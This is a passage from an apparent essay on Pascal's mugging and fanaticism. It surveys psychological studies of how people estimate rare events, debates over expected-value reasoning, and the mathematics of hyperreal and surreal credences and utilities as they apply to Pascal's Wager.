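Lieder and colleagues proposed the model as an account of how people think. To test it, they asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced each of a list of events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. After excluding 22 people who failed attention checks, they found that people overestimated the frequency of more extreme events by more, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated that of headaches. But the extreme events were also mostly rare, so rarity could have caused the overestimation. To separate the two, Lieder and colleagues used earlier experiments by Madan and colleagues, in which people chose between doors that paid different numbers of points. Extreme and moderate outcomes were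 equally frequent behind the risky doors, but people recalled the extreme ones first more often and overestimated how frequent they were, as the model predicts.

The model also did fairly well on choices between gambles with stated probabilities. In 60 problems from a forecasting competition held by the Technion, its predictions correlated at 0.88 with how often people took the riskier option. Its average squared error was smaller than that of the standard version of cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Two models built specifically to fit such data did better still. The fitted model does not show how people would treat a payoff of 10^18, because it rescales utilities to the range of the current choice and adds noise. With a payoff that large in the range, a loss of 1 would be far smaller than the noise.

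Later experiments in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* tested rarity and extremity together, with people learning the odds from experience. Participants chose as if rare outcomes happened less often than they did. Making a rare outcome extreme weakened this effect but did not reverse it. One explanation is that people rely on small samples, which often miss the rare event. An agent that samples outcomes by their probability would behave the same way. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites several earlier studies in which people overestimated the frequency of rare events but gave them too little weight in their decisions. Remembering an event as more common than it was therefore need not increase its influence on choice.

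People may also seek out rare outcomes. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants who drew numbers from skewed distributions saw too many of the rare values, which distorted the averages they experienced. Allowing 20 draws instead of 10 reduced the errors. None of these experiments tested probabilities near 10^-16, so they cannot show which kind of sampling people would use when faced with a mugger.

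### Better credences and the choice that remains

Ord's main criticism of Karnofsky's post was that it seemed to conflate two questions: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate expected values. Correcting for selection, for a prior or for a faulty argument affects only the second. An agent that makes these corrections well may end up with a credence of 10^-30 in the mugger's promise and refuse to pay, or with a credence of 10^-12 and pay more readily than before. Either way, if it maximises expected utility and its utilities are unbounded, it is still fanatical once its credences are fixed. The corrections also make almost no difference to the bank's offer, where the agent already knows the chance.

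Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky's post, argued in the comments that maximising expected value might be the right goal in the abstract, but that explicit calculations are so hard to get right that heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. This gives a finite agent a good reason not to act on its own calculation when it multiplies a probability of 10^-16 by a payoff of 10^18, but it does not imply that the act would be wrong if the numbers were correct.

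GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects adjusting a probability for uncertainty and then acting on the resulting expected value, on the grounds that an agent should be more hesitant when it is less sure of its reasoning. On this view, an agent should treat a poorly supported probability of 10^-16 differently from a well-supported one, even after every correction. Expected utility theory treats the two alike when the payoffs are the same, so an agent that wants to be more hesitant about the poorly supported one needs a different decision rule, and perhaps a way to represent its credence other than as a single number.

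## Infinitesimal credences and how evidence changes them

An infinitesimal credence is a single number from a number system larger than the reals. It is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, even one over a googolplex. An agent with an infinitesimal credence that the mugger will keep his promise thinks this is possible, but less likely than a fair coin landing heads a trillion times in a row.

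### Building the hyperreal numbers

For centuries mathematicians used infinitesimals without a consistent account of what they were. Abraham Robinson supplied one in the 1960s with the hyperreal numbers, an ordered number system that contains the reals together with infinitesimal and infinite numbers. Wenmackers, in *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, describes how to build them from infinite sequences of real numbers. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes the sequence 5, 5, 5, …, and adding or multiplying two sequences means adding or multiplying them position by position. The standard example of an infinitesimal is:

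ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …

To show that ε is smaller than 0.001, we have to compare it with the sequence 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, …. It is larger at the first 999 positions, equal at the 1,000th and smaller at every later one, so we need a rule for which positions count. The rule labels every set of positions as either decisive or negligible, and it has to meet four conditions:

- Every finite set is negligible.
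- If a set is decisive, the set of all the other positions is negligible, and vice versa.
- The positions that two decisive sets share form a decisive set.
- Any set that contains a decisive set is decisive.

One sequence is smaller than another if it is smaller at a decisive set of positions, and two sequences stand for the same number if they are equal at a decisive set. ε is smaller than 0.001 because its terms are below 0.001 at every position after the first 1,000, and those first 1,000 positions are negligible. Its terms also fall below any other positive real number after finitely many positions, so ε is smaller than every positive real number. But ε is greater than 0, because its terms are above 0 at every position.

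The second condition makes either the odd or the even positions decisive in a sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the sequence equals either 0 or 1, but the four conditions don't determine which. Many rules meet the conditions, and nobody can write one out in full. The proof that such a rule exists uses the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that asserts the existence of certain sets without describing them.

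Every finite hyperreal number is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its standard part. Taking the standard part of a credence rounds off anything infinitesimal.

| Number | Sequence | Standard part |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, … | 5 |
| ε | 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | 0 |
| ε² | 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 0 |
| 1/2 + ε | 3/2, 1, 5/6, … | 1/2 |
| 1/ε | 1, 2, 3, … | none, because the number is infinite |

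The hyperreals obey the same basic laws of arithmetic as the reals, so Bayes' theorem works for them in the usual way.

### Regularity

Philosophers wanted infinitesimal credences mainly to satisfy regularity, the requirement that only impossible propositions receive probability zero. With finitely many possibilities, an agent can easily satisfy regularity by giving each one a positive real number. This is harder in cases like the one Bernstein and Wattenberg discussed in 1969, in which a dart lands at a random point on a line from 0 to 1.

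If every point the dart could hit had the same positive real probability p, any collection of more than 1/p points would have a total probability above 1. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers use this argument in *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) to show that equal positive probabilities on an infinite set must be infinitesimal. Even if the probabilities are unequal, real values leave some points the dart could hit with probability zero. Fewer than n points can each have a probability above 1/n, so we could list every point with a positive probability by taking those above 1/2, then those above 1/3, and so on. But the points on a line are uncountable, so no list can include them all.

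Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, gives a more realistic case. Experiments narrow a physical constant to a range of values, and a scientist may be unable to rule out any exact value in that range. Yet the scientist's credence in each exact value has to be smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n.

David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both suggested in 1980 that hyperreal credences could preserve regularity. They argued that an agent with zero credence in B could not learn B, because the usual definition of P(A | B) divides by P(B). They also thought it stubborn to give a possible proposition a credence that no evidence could raise. Skyrms added that an agent with zero credence that the dart will hit the midpoint should think it fair to give away a bet that pays $1 if it does. The agent could lose by doing this and could not gain.

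Easwaran thinks defenders of real-valued credences can answer all of these arguments. Karl Popper's 1955 axioms treat conditional probability as basic, so P(A | B) can have a value even when P(B) is zero. An agent can also break the tie between giving the bet away and keeping it by using its knowledge of which outcomes are possible, in addition to their probabilities.

Infinitesimals do not guarantee regularity for every set of outcomes. Hájek imagines a spinner that can stop at any hyperreal number between 0 and 1, which has too many possible outcomes for the available credences to be regular. Alexander Pruss proved in 2013 that for any fixed set of probability values, some set of outcomes is too large for regularity. Benci and his colleagues avoid this by choosing a new number system for each set of outcomes.

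Regularity gives an agent no reason to replace a credence of 10^-16 in the mugger's promise with an infinitesimal one, since 10^-16 is already above zero.

### Updating on evidence

Suppose an agent's prior odds on a hypothesis are ε, and it sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of L. By Bayes' theorem:

posterior odds = L × ε

If L is finite, it is below some whole number n. For any positive real number r, r/n is also a positive real number, so ε is smaller than r/n, and n × ε is smaller than r. The posterior odds are therefore smaller than every positive real number. They stay that small after more evidence of this kind, because the product of finitely many finite likelihood ratios is finite. By contrast, a real prior of 10^-1000 rises to roughly even odds after about 3,322 bits of evidence.

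L can be infinite only if the evidence would have an infinitesimal probability if the hypothesis were false, because its probability if the hypothesis is true is at most 1. Only such evidence can raise an infinitesimal credence in the hypothesis to an ordinary one.

For example, suppose the dart's line is a metre long and the agent has a credence of ε that the dart will hit the exact midpoint. A camera then shows that the dart landed within a nanometre of the midpoint, which had a probability of 2 × 10^-9. The agent's new credence is ε/(2 × 10^-9), or 500 million times ε. A more precise camera would raise the multiple, but however precise the camera, the credence would stay infinitesimal. If the agent instead learned that the dart had hit either the exact midpoint or the exact quarter point, which had a probability of 2ε, its credence in the midpoint would rise to 1/2.

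Even evidence with an infinitesimal probability may not raise an infinitesimal credence to a non-infinitesimal one. Suppose the prior odds of a hypothesis are ε², where ε is a positive infinitesimal, and the evidence is certain if the hypothesis is true and has probability ε if it is false. The posterior odds are then ε, which is still infinitesimal.

A finite agent may never meet evidence strong enough to raise an infinitesimal credence to a non-infinitesimal one. Suppose all its observations come from a sensor whose readings are a million bits long, and it allows a 10^-100 chance of a fault that makes every possible reading equally likely. Every reading then has a probability of at least 10^-100 × 2^-1,000,000, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Because this probability is real and positive, no reading can have an infinite likelihood ratio. If the agent began with an infinitesimal credence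 in the mugger's powers, it would be harder to convince than Pascal's Muggle, who could have changed his mind after a googol bits of evidence.

This undermines the argument from stubbornness. Easwaran points out that an agent with infinitesimal credences needs infinitesimally probable evidence to change its mind, just as an agent with Popper's conditional probabilities and a credence of zero needs evidence that had probability zero. Both agents can change their minds if they can learn such evidence, and he thinks there is nothing wrong with being stubborn if they can't. His view seems right for the dart, since no measurement could confirm that it hit one exact point, but less convincing for a hypothesis that predicts something anyone could see, such as a gap in the sky.

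### An infinite run of heads

Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals cannot save regularity for an endless series of coin tosses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second forever. Let A be the proposition that every toss lands heads, and B the proposition that every toss after the first does. The argument, which Easwaran sets out with a second coin to make the comparison clearer, goes as follows:

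1. A requires everything that B does and one more head, so P(A) = ½ × P(B).
2. B is also an endless run of heads at one-second intervals, and differs from A only in starting a second later. Events of exactly the same type should have the same probability, so P(A) = P(B).
3. Therefore P(A) = ½ × P(A), which is true only if P(A) = 0.

Defenders of infinitesimals reject the second step because B could also come true through a tail followed by endless heads. If that outcome has a positive probability, as regularity requires, B has to be more probable than A. Wenmackers describes replies along these lines by Weintraub and others, and Parker's argument that they fail. Williamson's argument shows that an agent has to give up either regularity or the natural idea that the starting time makes no difference, but not that infinitesimal probabilities are inconsistent.

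Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes*, object that Williamson builds his conclusion into the way he numbers the tosses. With the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3, …, we can remove the first toss and renumber the rest as if nothing had changed. They suggest numbering the tosses up to an infinite hyperreal whole number H instead. The probability of all heads is then 2^-H. Without the first toss it is 2^-(H−1), which is twice as large, just as fifty-two heads in a row are twice as likely as fifty-three. This is consistent, but unlike Williamson's series, the new one has a last toss.

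Easwaran shows that the new series can't be used to calculate a probability for the old one. If all H tosses land heads, then so does every finitely numbered toss, so the probability of A must be at least 2^-H. This holds for every infinite H, and for any infinitesimal, some infinite H makes 2^-H larger. The probability of A would therefore have to be above every infinitesimal and below every positive real number, and no hyperreal number is. A defender would have to assign A a probability in some other way.

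A fair spinner raises the same problem. Bottazzi and Katz show that their infinitesimal models can keep probabilities the same when the circle is rotated by any rational fraction of a full turn, but not for every angle. Ordinary real-valued probability keeps them the same for every angle, but assigns each exact stopping point a probability of zero.

### Which infinitesimal?

Pruss objects that nothing determines which infinitesimal an agent should use. Suppose the agent's credence that the dart will hit the midpoint is ε. If it doubled this and every other infinitesimal part of its credences, it would make exactly the same choices between bets with finite payoffs. To compare an expected utility of 3 + 5ε with one of 3 + 4ε, the agent looks at the real parts first and uses the infinitesimal parts only if the real parts are equal. Doubling all the infinitesimal parts never changes the order.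 (The doubling could matter if some utilities were infinite, as in Pascal's Wager.)

Adam Elga raised a similar problem in 2004 for chances in the laws of nature. Many hyperreal probability functions agree with the same real-valued chances to within an infinitesimal, and for any infinitesimal probability, some such function assigns it to the actual history of the world.

Bottazzi and Katz reply that doubling the infinitesimal parts produces a function outside the class that mathematicians use when working with hyperreals, because the standard methods for carrying results over from the reals don't apply to it. Their own models of the spinner use a set of H points, each with probability 1/H, so the choice of points determines every probability. They add that real-valued probabilities aren't unique either if every set of points on the circle must have a probability.

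The comparison with real-valued probabilities is fair, but hyperreal theories disagree even about the probability of a single point, whereas real-valued theories agree about every point and interval and disagree only about sets that a finite agent is unlikely to bet on. Fixing the set of points doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because an agent with no reason to prefer H points to 2H points has no reason to prefer 1/H to 1/(2H). A mugger's promise also involves no circle of equally likely points from which to choose such a set.

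### Could a finite agent have such credences?

Easwaran argues that the hyperreals have more structure than any physical agent's beliefs could have. His argument relies on ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice:

1. An agent's credences depend entirely on the physical facts. Some function takes a full description of the physical world, an agent and a proposition, and gives the agent's credence in that proposition.
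2. This function is not so complex that ZF leaves its existence undecided.
3. Real numbers are enough to describe every physical quantity.
4. ZF does leave undecided whether any function turns real-number inputs into hyperreal outputs that aren't ordinary reals.
5. So no physical agent has infinitesimal credences in ordinary propositions, meaning those that don't themselves mention hyperreals or something similar.

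The fourth premise is a mathematical result. Such a hyperreal number could be used to define a set of real numbers that cannot be assigned a length, and ZF cannot prove that such sets exist. The second premise is weaker than the common view that a computer could simulate any mental process, because ZF can prove the existence of many functions that no computer can calculate. Easwaran grants that the first and third premises can be disputed. For instance, if voltages in the brain could take hyperreal values, credences might too. But he thinks it would be odd to settle a question about physics by appealing to regularity.

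Bottazzi and Katz answer the charge of excess complexity with newer theories of infinitesimals. Hrbacek and Katz developed one in which the real numbers already include infinitesimals, and an extra term, "standard", picks out the familiar real numbers. The theory needs only a weak form of the axiom of choice and proves nothing new about ordinary mathematics. People can therefore reason about infinitesimals without strong assumptions, but the theory doesn't identify any physical fact that would make one infinitesimal, rather than another, a particular agent's credence.

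Memory is less of an obstacle, because a program can treat ε as a symbol and store 1/2 + 3ε as the pair of numbers 1/2 and 3. The smallest number system that adds one infinitesimal to the reals contains only the numbers we can write using real numbers, ε and ordinary arithmetic. Easwaran's argument is about Robinson's hyperreals, and he leaves open whether a simpler system might do better.

A finite agent also has less need for infinitesimals, because if it distinguishes only finitely many possibilities, it can satisfy regularity with ordinary positive numbers. But Easwaran allows that an agent could have credences about infinitely many points on a dartboard without storing each one, by being disposed to treat all parts of the board alike.

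### Comparing lists of real numbers

An agent can get much of what infinitesimals offer by storing a short list of ordinary probability functions in order of priority. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel developed this approach, called lexicographic probability, in 1991. The agent compares two acts by their expected utility under the first function. If they tie, it uses the second function, and if they tie again, the third, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

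Halpern's *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* gives an example in which a ball is in either the left or the right box. The first probability function gives each box a probability of 1/2, and the second gives the left box a probability of 1.

| Bet | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit if the ball is on the left | 0.5 | 1 |
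| 1 unit if it is on the right | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.01 units if it is on the right | 0.505 | 0 |

The agent prefers the first bet to the second, but prefers the third to both. It considers the left box very slightly more likely, but not by enough to outweigh any real difference in the prize. An agent with credences of 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε would make the same choices. Halpern proves that with finitely many states, for each list there is an infinitesimal probability function that ranks all bets with real payoffs in the same way, and vice versa.

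To update on evidence, the agent discards every function that gave the evidence probability zero and applies Bayes' theorem to the rest. Suppose its first function gives heads and tails probability 1/2 each, and its second gives probability 0.99 to the coin landing on its edge and 0.01 to the coin vanishing. If the agent learns for certain that the coin landed neither heads nor tails, it discards the first function, and its credence that the coin landed on its edge becomes 0.99.

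Now suppose the agent only hears a witness say that the coin is on its edge. If the first function allows a one-in-a-million chance that a witness would say this falsely, the report doesn't rule that function out, so the agent keeps it and concludes that the witness is wrong. The first function still gives a thousand independent witnesses a 10^-6000 chance of all being mistaken, so the agent would disbelieve them too, just as it would if it had an infinitesimal credence that the coin is on its edge.

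Lists keep the main advantages of infinitesimals for a finite agent. If every possibility has a positive probability somewhere on the list, the agent can learn that any of them is true, and it can choose an act that is better only in some remote case. When the functions cover separate possibilities, the agent needs to store only a level and one real number for each possibility. The agent also avoids Pruss's objection, because the list doesn't specify how much smaller the second level is than the first. Easwaran thinks that whether such an agent really satisfies regularity is mostly a question of terminology.

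Halpern shows that infinitesimal probabilities are more general than lists of probability functions when there are infinitely many states. For example, in a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, no function on the list can give all the tickets the same positive real probability. Lists also make independence harder to handle. If two independent events each have probability ε, multiplication gives ε² for both happening, but an agent with a list has to add another level and decide what belongs there.

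An agent that moves the mugger's promise to the second level of a list also loses its original credence of 10^-16, which an agent that rounds down would keep for later updating. Evidence that would have brought the promise back above the rounding threshold then leaves it on the second level. The theory doesn't specify which possibilities belong on that level, so the agent would have to decide for itself that a credence of 10^-16 was small enough to move there.

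## Decisions with infinitesimal credences and infinite utilities

Suppose the agent in the standard mugging has a credence of ε, a positive infinitesimal, that the mugger will keep his promise. Its expected utility from paying is:

(ε × 10^18) − 1

An infinitesimal multiplied by a finite number is still infinitesimal, so the expected utility of paying is infinitesimally close to −1 and the agent refuses. Promising 3↑↑↑↑3 units instead doesn't help the mugger, because that number is finite too.

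Unlike an agent that rounds down to zero, this agent would still take the deal if it were free. Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, describe someone with the same attitude. Rene can have a free ticket in a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number and a prize of $10. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she wouldn't pay any amount of money for it, however small. Chen and Rubio infer that her credence in winning is a positive infinitesimal.

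In *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, Lehmann proposes a rule that lets an agent ignore an improvement, even one with no downside, if it is small enough relative to what is already at stake. For positive x and y, x counts as larger than y only if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. An agent with an infinitesimal credence that a die will land on one of its edges is therefore indifferent between betting on a six and betting on "a six or an edge", although the second bet dominates the first. But it still prefers a bet on all twelve edges to a bet on one of them. Agents that round tiny probabilities down to zero have difficulty comparing two remote chances in this way.

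Infinitesimal credences also avoid the accumulation problem that rounding faces. If each of a billion events has probability ε, the probability that at least one happens is at most a billion times ε, which is still infinitesimal. But this does not help with the billion missiles or the bank's offer, where the agent knows that the chances are real numbers, and the agent still stakes its unit with the bank.

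An agent with an infinitesimal credence in the mugger's promise can refuse him and still accept fanaticism, because fanaticism concerns only real probabilities. The agent can agree that a credence of 10^-1000 would oblige it to pay for a large enough finite prize. Its refusal depends entirely on its credence being infinitesimal, so it needs a good reason to have such a credence.

### The boundary argument

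An agent can hardly give an infinitesimal credence to every promise a stranger makes. People sometimes do repay a favour with a little extra. Let c(n) be the agent's credence that the mugger will deliver n units if it pays him, and call a credence "ordinary" if it is positive and not infinitesimal. The difficulty is then as follows:

1. c(1) is ordinary.
2. If c(n) is infinitesimal for some finite n, there is a smallest such number, N.
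3. c(N − 1) is ordinary and c(N) is infinitesimal, so c(N − 1) is infinitely many times as large as c(N). Adding one unit to the promise reduces the agent's credence by more than any finite factor.
4. If c(n) is not infinitesimal for any finite n, every finite promise has an ordinary credence, and the original problem returns.

The jump at N is odd, and it doesn't protect the agent from smaller promises. Suppose c(n) is 10^-12 for promises of up to 10^15 units and infinitesimal for larger ones. After the agent pays its unit, a promise of 10^15 + 1 units is worth almost exactly −1, but a promise of 10^15 is worth 999, so the mugger only has to promise slightly less. Paying is never worthwhile only if c(n) × n is at most 1 for every promise up to the boundary. With a constant credence of 10^-12, the largest promise given a non-infinitesimal credence can be at most 10^12 units.

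Even then, the mugger can split his offer into 1,000 promises of 10^12 units each and charge a thousandth of a unit for each. If the agent judges each promise on its own, it expects to gain 0.999 units from each deal and accepts them all. But if the promises depend on the same powers and will all be kept or all be broken, the agent has a credence of 10^-12 that it will receive 10^15 units in total, which the boundary was supposed to rule out. To be consistent, the agent must have at most an infinitesimal credence that a mugger who can keep one of the promises will keep two.

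### What could justify the jump?

The jump might occur because larger promises require a different kind of explanation. The mugger could deliver a few units by ordinary means, but beyond some point he would need magic, and the agent might give magic an infinitesimal credence. The agent would then have to know where ordinary means run out. If it gives an ordinary credence to each of several possible limits, and thinks the mugger might deliver that much, its credence in his promise stays ordinary up to the highest limit. Uncertainty about the limit therefore moves the jump to a larger promise but does not make it gradual. If the agent has an ordinary credence that there is no limit, and that the mugger would then keep any finite promise, the jump never occurs. The history of physics, including Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth, suggests that the agent should have some ordinary credence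 that its ideas about what is possible are wrong.

The agent may instead have learned to give large promises an infinitesimal credence. In a second case from Chen and Rubio, Blaise has a ticket for salvation, and at first he will not sell it at any price. After seeing a lot of evidence that the ticket is fake, he is willing to sell it but still would not give it away. Since his utility for salvation is infinite, Chen and Rubio conclude that his credence in the ticket has become infinitesimal. They find these preferences intuitively rational, but ordinary evidence could not have produced them. Bayes' theorem can turn an ordinary credence into an infinitesimal one only if the likelihood ratio is infinitesimal, and can do the reverse only if the ratio is infinite. A finite agent with fallible senses may never see such evidence, so its prior would already have to give large promises infinitesimal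 credence.

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) mentions a reason to have infinitesimal priors. There are infinitely many hypotheses about which god a person must wager for, and someone with no reason to favour any of them might spread their credence evenly, making each credence infinitesimal. An agent could also spread its credence evenly over every whole number of units the mugger might pay. But then a payment of exactly 1 unit would be as improbable as one of exactly 10^18, so there would be no jump in credence between them. Worse, nearly all of the agent's credence would be on payments above 10^18. A simplicity prior doesn't spread credence evenly, and it gives an ordinary credence to any hypothesis that a finite program can describe.

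None of these reasons supports a jump at a particular finite payoff. An agent's credence can become infinitesimal without a jump, but only when the payoff is infinite. If the credence in a payoff of n is c(n) = 1/n, it is ordinary for every finite n and infinitesimal for every infinite n. This series has no first infinitesimal credence because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal number.

### Infinite payoffs

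Let ω be the infinite hyperreal number represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, so that 1/ω is infinitesimal. If the agent's credence in the mugger's promise is 1/ω, the value of paying 1 unit depends on the size of the infinite payoff he promises.

| Promised payoff | Credence × payoff | Expected utility of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^18/ω, infinitesimal | just above −1 |
| √ω | 1/√ω, infinitesimal | just above −1 |
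| ω | 1 | 0 |
| 100ω | 100 | 99 |
| ω² | ω, infinite | infinite |

The promise of 100ω has the same expected utility as the standard mugging. An infinitesimal credence therefore protects an agent only from promises too small to offset it.

Hájek credits Graham Oppy with applying this point to Pascal's Wager in 1990. Suppose salvation is worth ω, a life without religion is worth 0, and a religious life is worth −5 if God does not exist. Someone with a credence of 1/ω in God's existence values wagering for God at about 1 − 5 = −4, and so declines. Someone with a credence of 1/√ω values it at about √ω, which is infinite, and so accepts. Both people have infinitesimal credences and value salvation equally, but they should make opposite choices.

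Wenmackers (2018) argues in *Do Infinitesimal Probabilities Neutralize the Infinite Utility in Pascal's Wager?* that any decision theory for such cases should satisfy a "harmony" condition, meaning that it can combine infinite utilities with infinitesimal probabilities. Hyperreal expected utility does this by taking both from the same number system. A small enough infinitesimal credence can then neutralise an infinite utility. Wenmackers compares this to versions of the Wager with a very large finite prize, where the result also depends on the exact probability and utility.

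An agent that maximises expected utility, and whose utilities can be any hyperreal number, is fanatical about infinitesimal probabilities as well as real ones. By the transfer principle, any first-order statement (roughly, one that generalises about numbers but not about sets of numbers) that is true of the reals is also true of the hyperreals. For any positive real numbers p and v, there is a real number V such that p × V is greater than v, so the same is true of positive hyperreals. The mugger can therefore persuade an agent whose credence in the offer is infinitesimal by offering a large enough infinite prize.

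Even if the agent thinks nobody can deliver an infinite payoff, it can refuse to pay only if its credence in the payoff is infinitesimal. With an ordinary credence of even 10^-100 that someone can deliver a payoff of ω, and will if paid, paying is worth 10^-100 × ω, which is more than any finite amount. An infinitesimal credence also has to be small enough. The leverage penalty's 1/N rate gives a payoff of ω a credence of 1/ω and an expected value of 1. If the prior falls only as 1/√N, the expected value is √ω, which is still infinite. How fast the agent's credence falls as the promised payoff grows matters as much for infinite payoffs as for finite ones.

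Pascal seems to have anticipated the problem. According to Hájek, Pascal excludes infinitesimal probabilities when he says that one must give everything if there is "not an infinity of chances of loss" against the chance of gain. But Hájek and Jackson point out that elsewhere in the same argument, Pascal says it would be right to wager with only one favourable chance among an infinity, if the prize were an infinity of infinitely happy life.

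Another way to represent infinite value does support this last claim. Hájek describes an agent that keeps separate totals of "earthly" and "heavenly" value. It compares acts by their expected heavenly value first and considers earthly value only to break ties. If salvation is worth 1 unit of heavenly value, an infinitesimal credence in God gives wagering an infinitesimal heavenly expectation, which still outweighs any amount of earthly value. The prospect of salvation therefore decides this agent's choice at any positive credence, even an infinitesimal one.

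An agent can also assign infinite utility to something it already has. Lehmann discusses Robert Aumann's argument that utilities should be bounded, because otherwise some prize would be so good that a tiny chance of it would be better than a long and happy life. Lehmann replies that this is no objection to giving the long and happy life itself an infinite utility, perhaps even the highest possible. An agent with such utilities would never stake its life on a small chance of a mugger's prize. But it would be fanatical about safety, because it would give up every finite good for any real reduction in its risk of early death, however small.

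### Mixed strategies

When salvation is worth ∞, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God is as good as wagering outright. The coin toss is a mixed strategy, a plan that leads to one act with some probability and to another otherwise. Other mixed strategies are to wager for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a meteor passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling. Hájek develops this objection from earlier points by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff, and argues that it applies to everything a person might do.

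People do not have to adopt such a plan deliberately. Someone who goes out for a beer instead of thinking about the Wager might still end up wagering for God, and a devil worshipper might convert. Regularity requires giving both possibilities positive probability. If these probabilities are real numbers, going for a beer and worshipping the devil both have infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that Pascal's argument is invalid, since its premises do not single out wagering for God. If every act is equally good, practical reasoning is useless, and he takes this to refute using ∞ in this way in decision theory.

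One reply adds a rule that the agent should break the tie by choosing the act that makes salvation most probable. Hájek thinks the rule is plausible but notes that Pascal's argument does not contain it.

With hyperreal utilities, the options no longer have equal expected utility. Suppose salvation is worth ω, the agent's credence in God is 0.1, and every other outcome is worth 0. Wagering outright is worth 0.1ω and the coin toss is worth 0.05ω. A one-in-a-million chance of wagering is worth 0.0000001ω, which is infinite but a million times smaller than the value of wagering outright. The beer still has infinite expected utility if there is a real probability that the drinker will convert, but less than wagering outright.

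The surreal numbers, which John Conway invented in the 1970s, give the same answers. Each surreal number lies between two sets of numbers built earlier. The construction starts with 0, for which both sets are empty, then produces 1 above it and −1 below it. After infinitely many steps, it produces a number greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on, also written ω. The surreals include every real number as well as infinite and infinitesimal ones, and obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic.

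Chen and Rubio show the difference with a series of coin bets. The table compares the results with ∞ and with the surreal ω.

| Heads | Tails | Value using ∞ | Value using ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite gain | +10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 + 5,000 |
| Infinite gain | 0 | ∞ | ω/2 |
| Infinite gain | −10,000 | ∞ | ω/2 − 5,000 |
| Infinite gain | Equal infinite loss | undefined | 0 |

The first bet dominates the second, and the second dominates the third, but an agent that uses ∞ is indifferent among all three. An agent that uses ω ranks them correctly.

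Hyperreal and surreal utilities also answer a more basic objection. The usual justification for maximising expected utility is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising the expectation of some real-valued utility. One of these axioms, continuity, requires that if an agent prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, some real probability of salvation is exactly as good as $1. But if salvation has infinite utility, any positive real probability of it is better than $1, and zero probability is worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* put it, Pascal's premise about infinite utility is in tension with his premise about maximising expected utility.

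Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a version of the theorem with a continuity axiom weakened to allow infinitesimal probabilities. For example, a 1/ω chance of a salvation worth ω is exactly as good as 1 unit of utility. Chen and Rubio prove a similar theorem for surreal utilities when there are finitely many possible states of the world. Both theorems assume that the agent has preferences over gambles with infinitesimal chances, even if it never gives an infinitesimal credence to God's existence, and this is a strong assumption for a finite agent.

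### What these theories give up

Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, and wrote that "unity added to infinity adds nothing to it". That is true of ∞, but ω + 1 is greater than ω, so with hyperreal or surreal utilities, salvation plus an apple is better than salvation alone. Hájek argued that if adding a finite good to salvation makes no difference to its value, then neither does multiplying that value by a positive real probability. He concluded that no version of the Wager could make salvation impossible to improve on and also make a higher probability of it better than a lower one.

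Herzberg shows that this is mathematically possible after all, by constructing a set of numbers whose largest member stays the same when a finite number is added to it but shrinks when multiplied by a positive probability below 1. However, he can represent an agent's preferences with these numbers only under restrictive conditions. One is that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes other than salvation, so it would not care whether it kept its wallet. Herzberg also doubts that salvation has to be unimprovable, since a saved person might be happier if their loved ones were saved too. Chen and Rubio question whether it is rational not to care about the extra apple.

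A more important problem for Pascal's argument is that the agent's choice now depends on its exact credences. Chen and Rubio imagine three gods. Zeus rewards only his own followers, Athena rewards everyone, and Apollo rewards only atheists. Each reward is worth ω and each punishment −ω, and an ordinary life is worth 100 if there are no gods.

| Credences (Zeus, Athena, Apollo, no gods) | Follow Zeus | Be an atheist |
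|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 10 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.1ω + 50 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The agent should follow Zeus if it has the credences in the top row and be an atheist if it has those in the bottom row. Pascal wanted an argument that would work for anyone with a positive credence in God. Chen and Rubio conclude that he cannot have one, because the agent has to weigh the evidence for each god.

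But some gods' rewards can still decide the choice when there is little evidence for those gods. In another of their examples, Apollo's reward for atheists is so large that no finite multiple of Zeus's infinite reward can match it. A credence of 0.1 in Apollo then makes atheism the best choice, as would any other positive real credence, even 10^-100. Zeus's reward outweighs Apollo's only if the credence in Apollo is a sufficiently small infinitesimal. A prize at one level of infinity exceeds every finite multiple of a prize at the level below, just as an infinite prize exceeds every finite one, so a mugger who can offer prizes at higher levels can always raise his offer.

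The choice of infinite number can look arbitrary. Herzberg replies that even ordinary utilities are fixed only up to a choice of zero and unit. This reply works well when the credence in God is a real number, as he assumes, because any infinite number then makes wagering best. It works less well if the credence is infinitesimal. Multiplying every utility by the same factor still doesn't change the decision, but doubling only the value of salvation, with the wallet still worth 1 unit, can reverse it.

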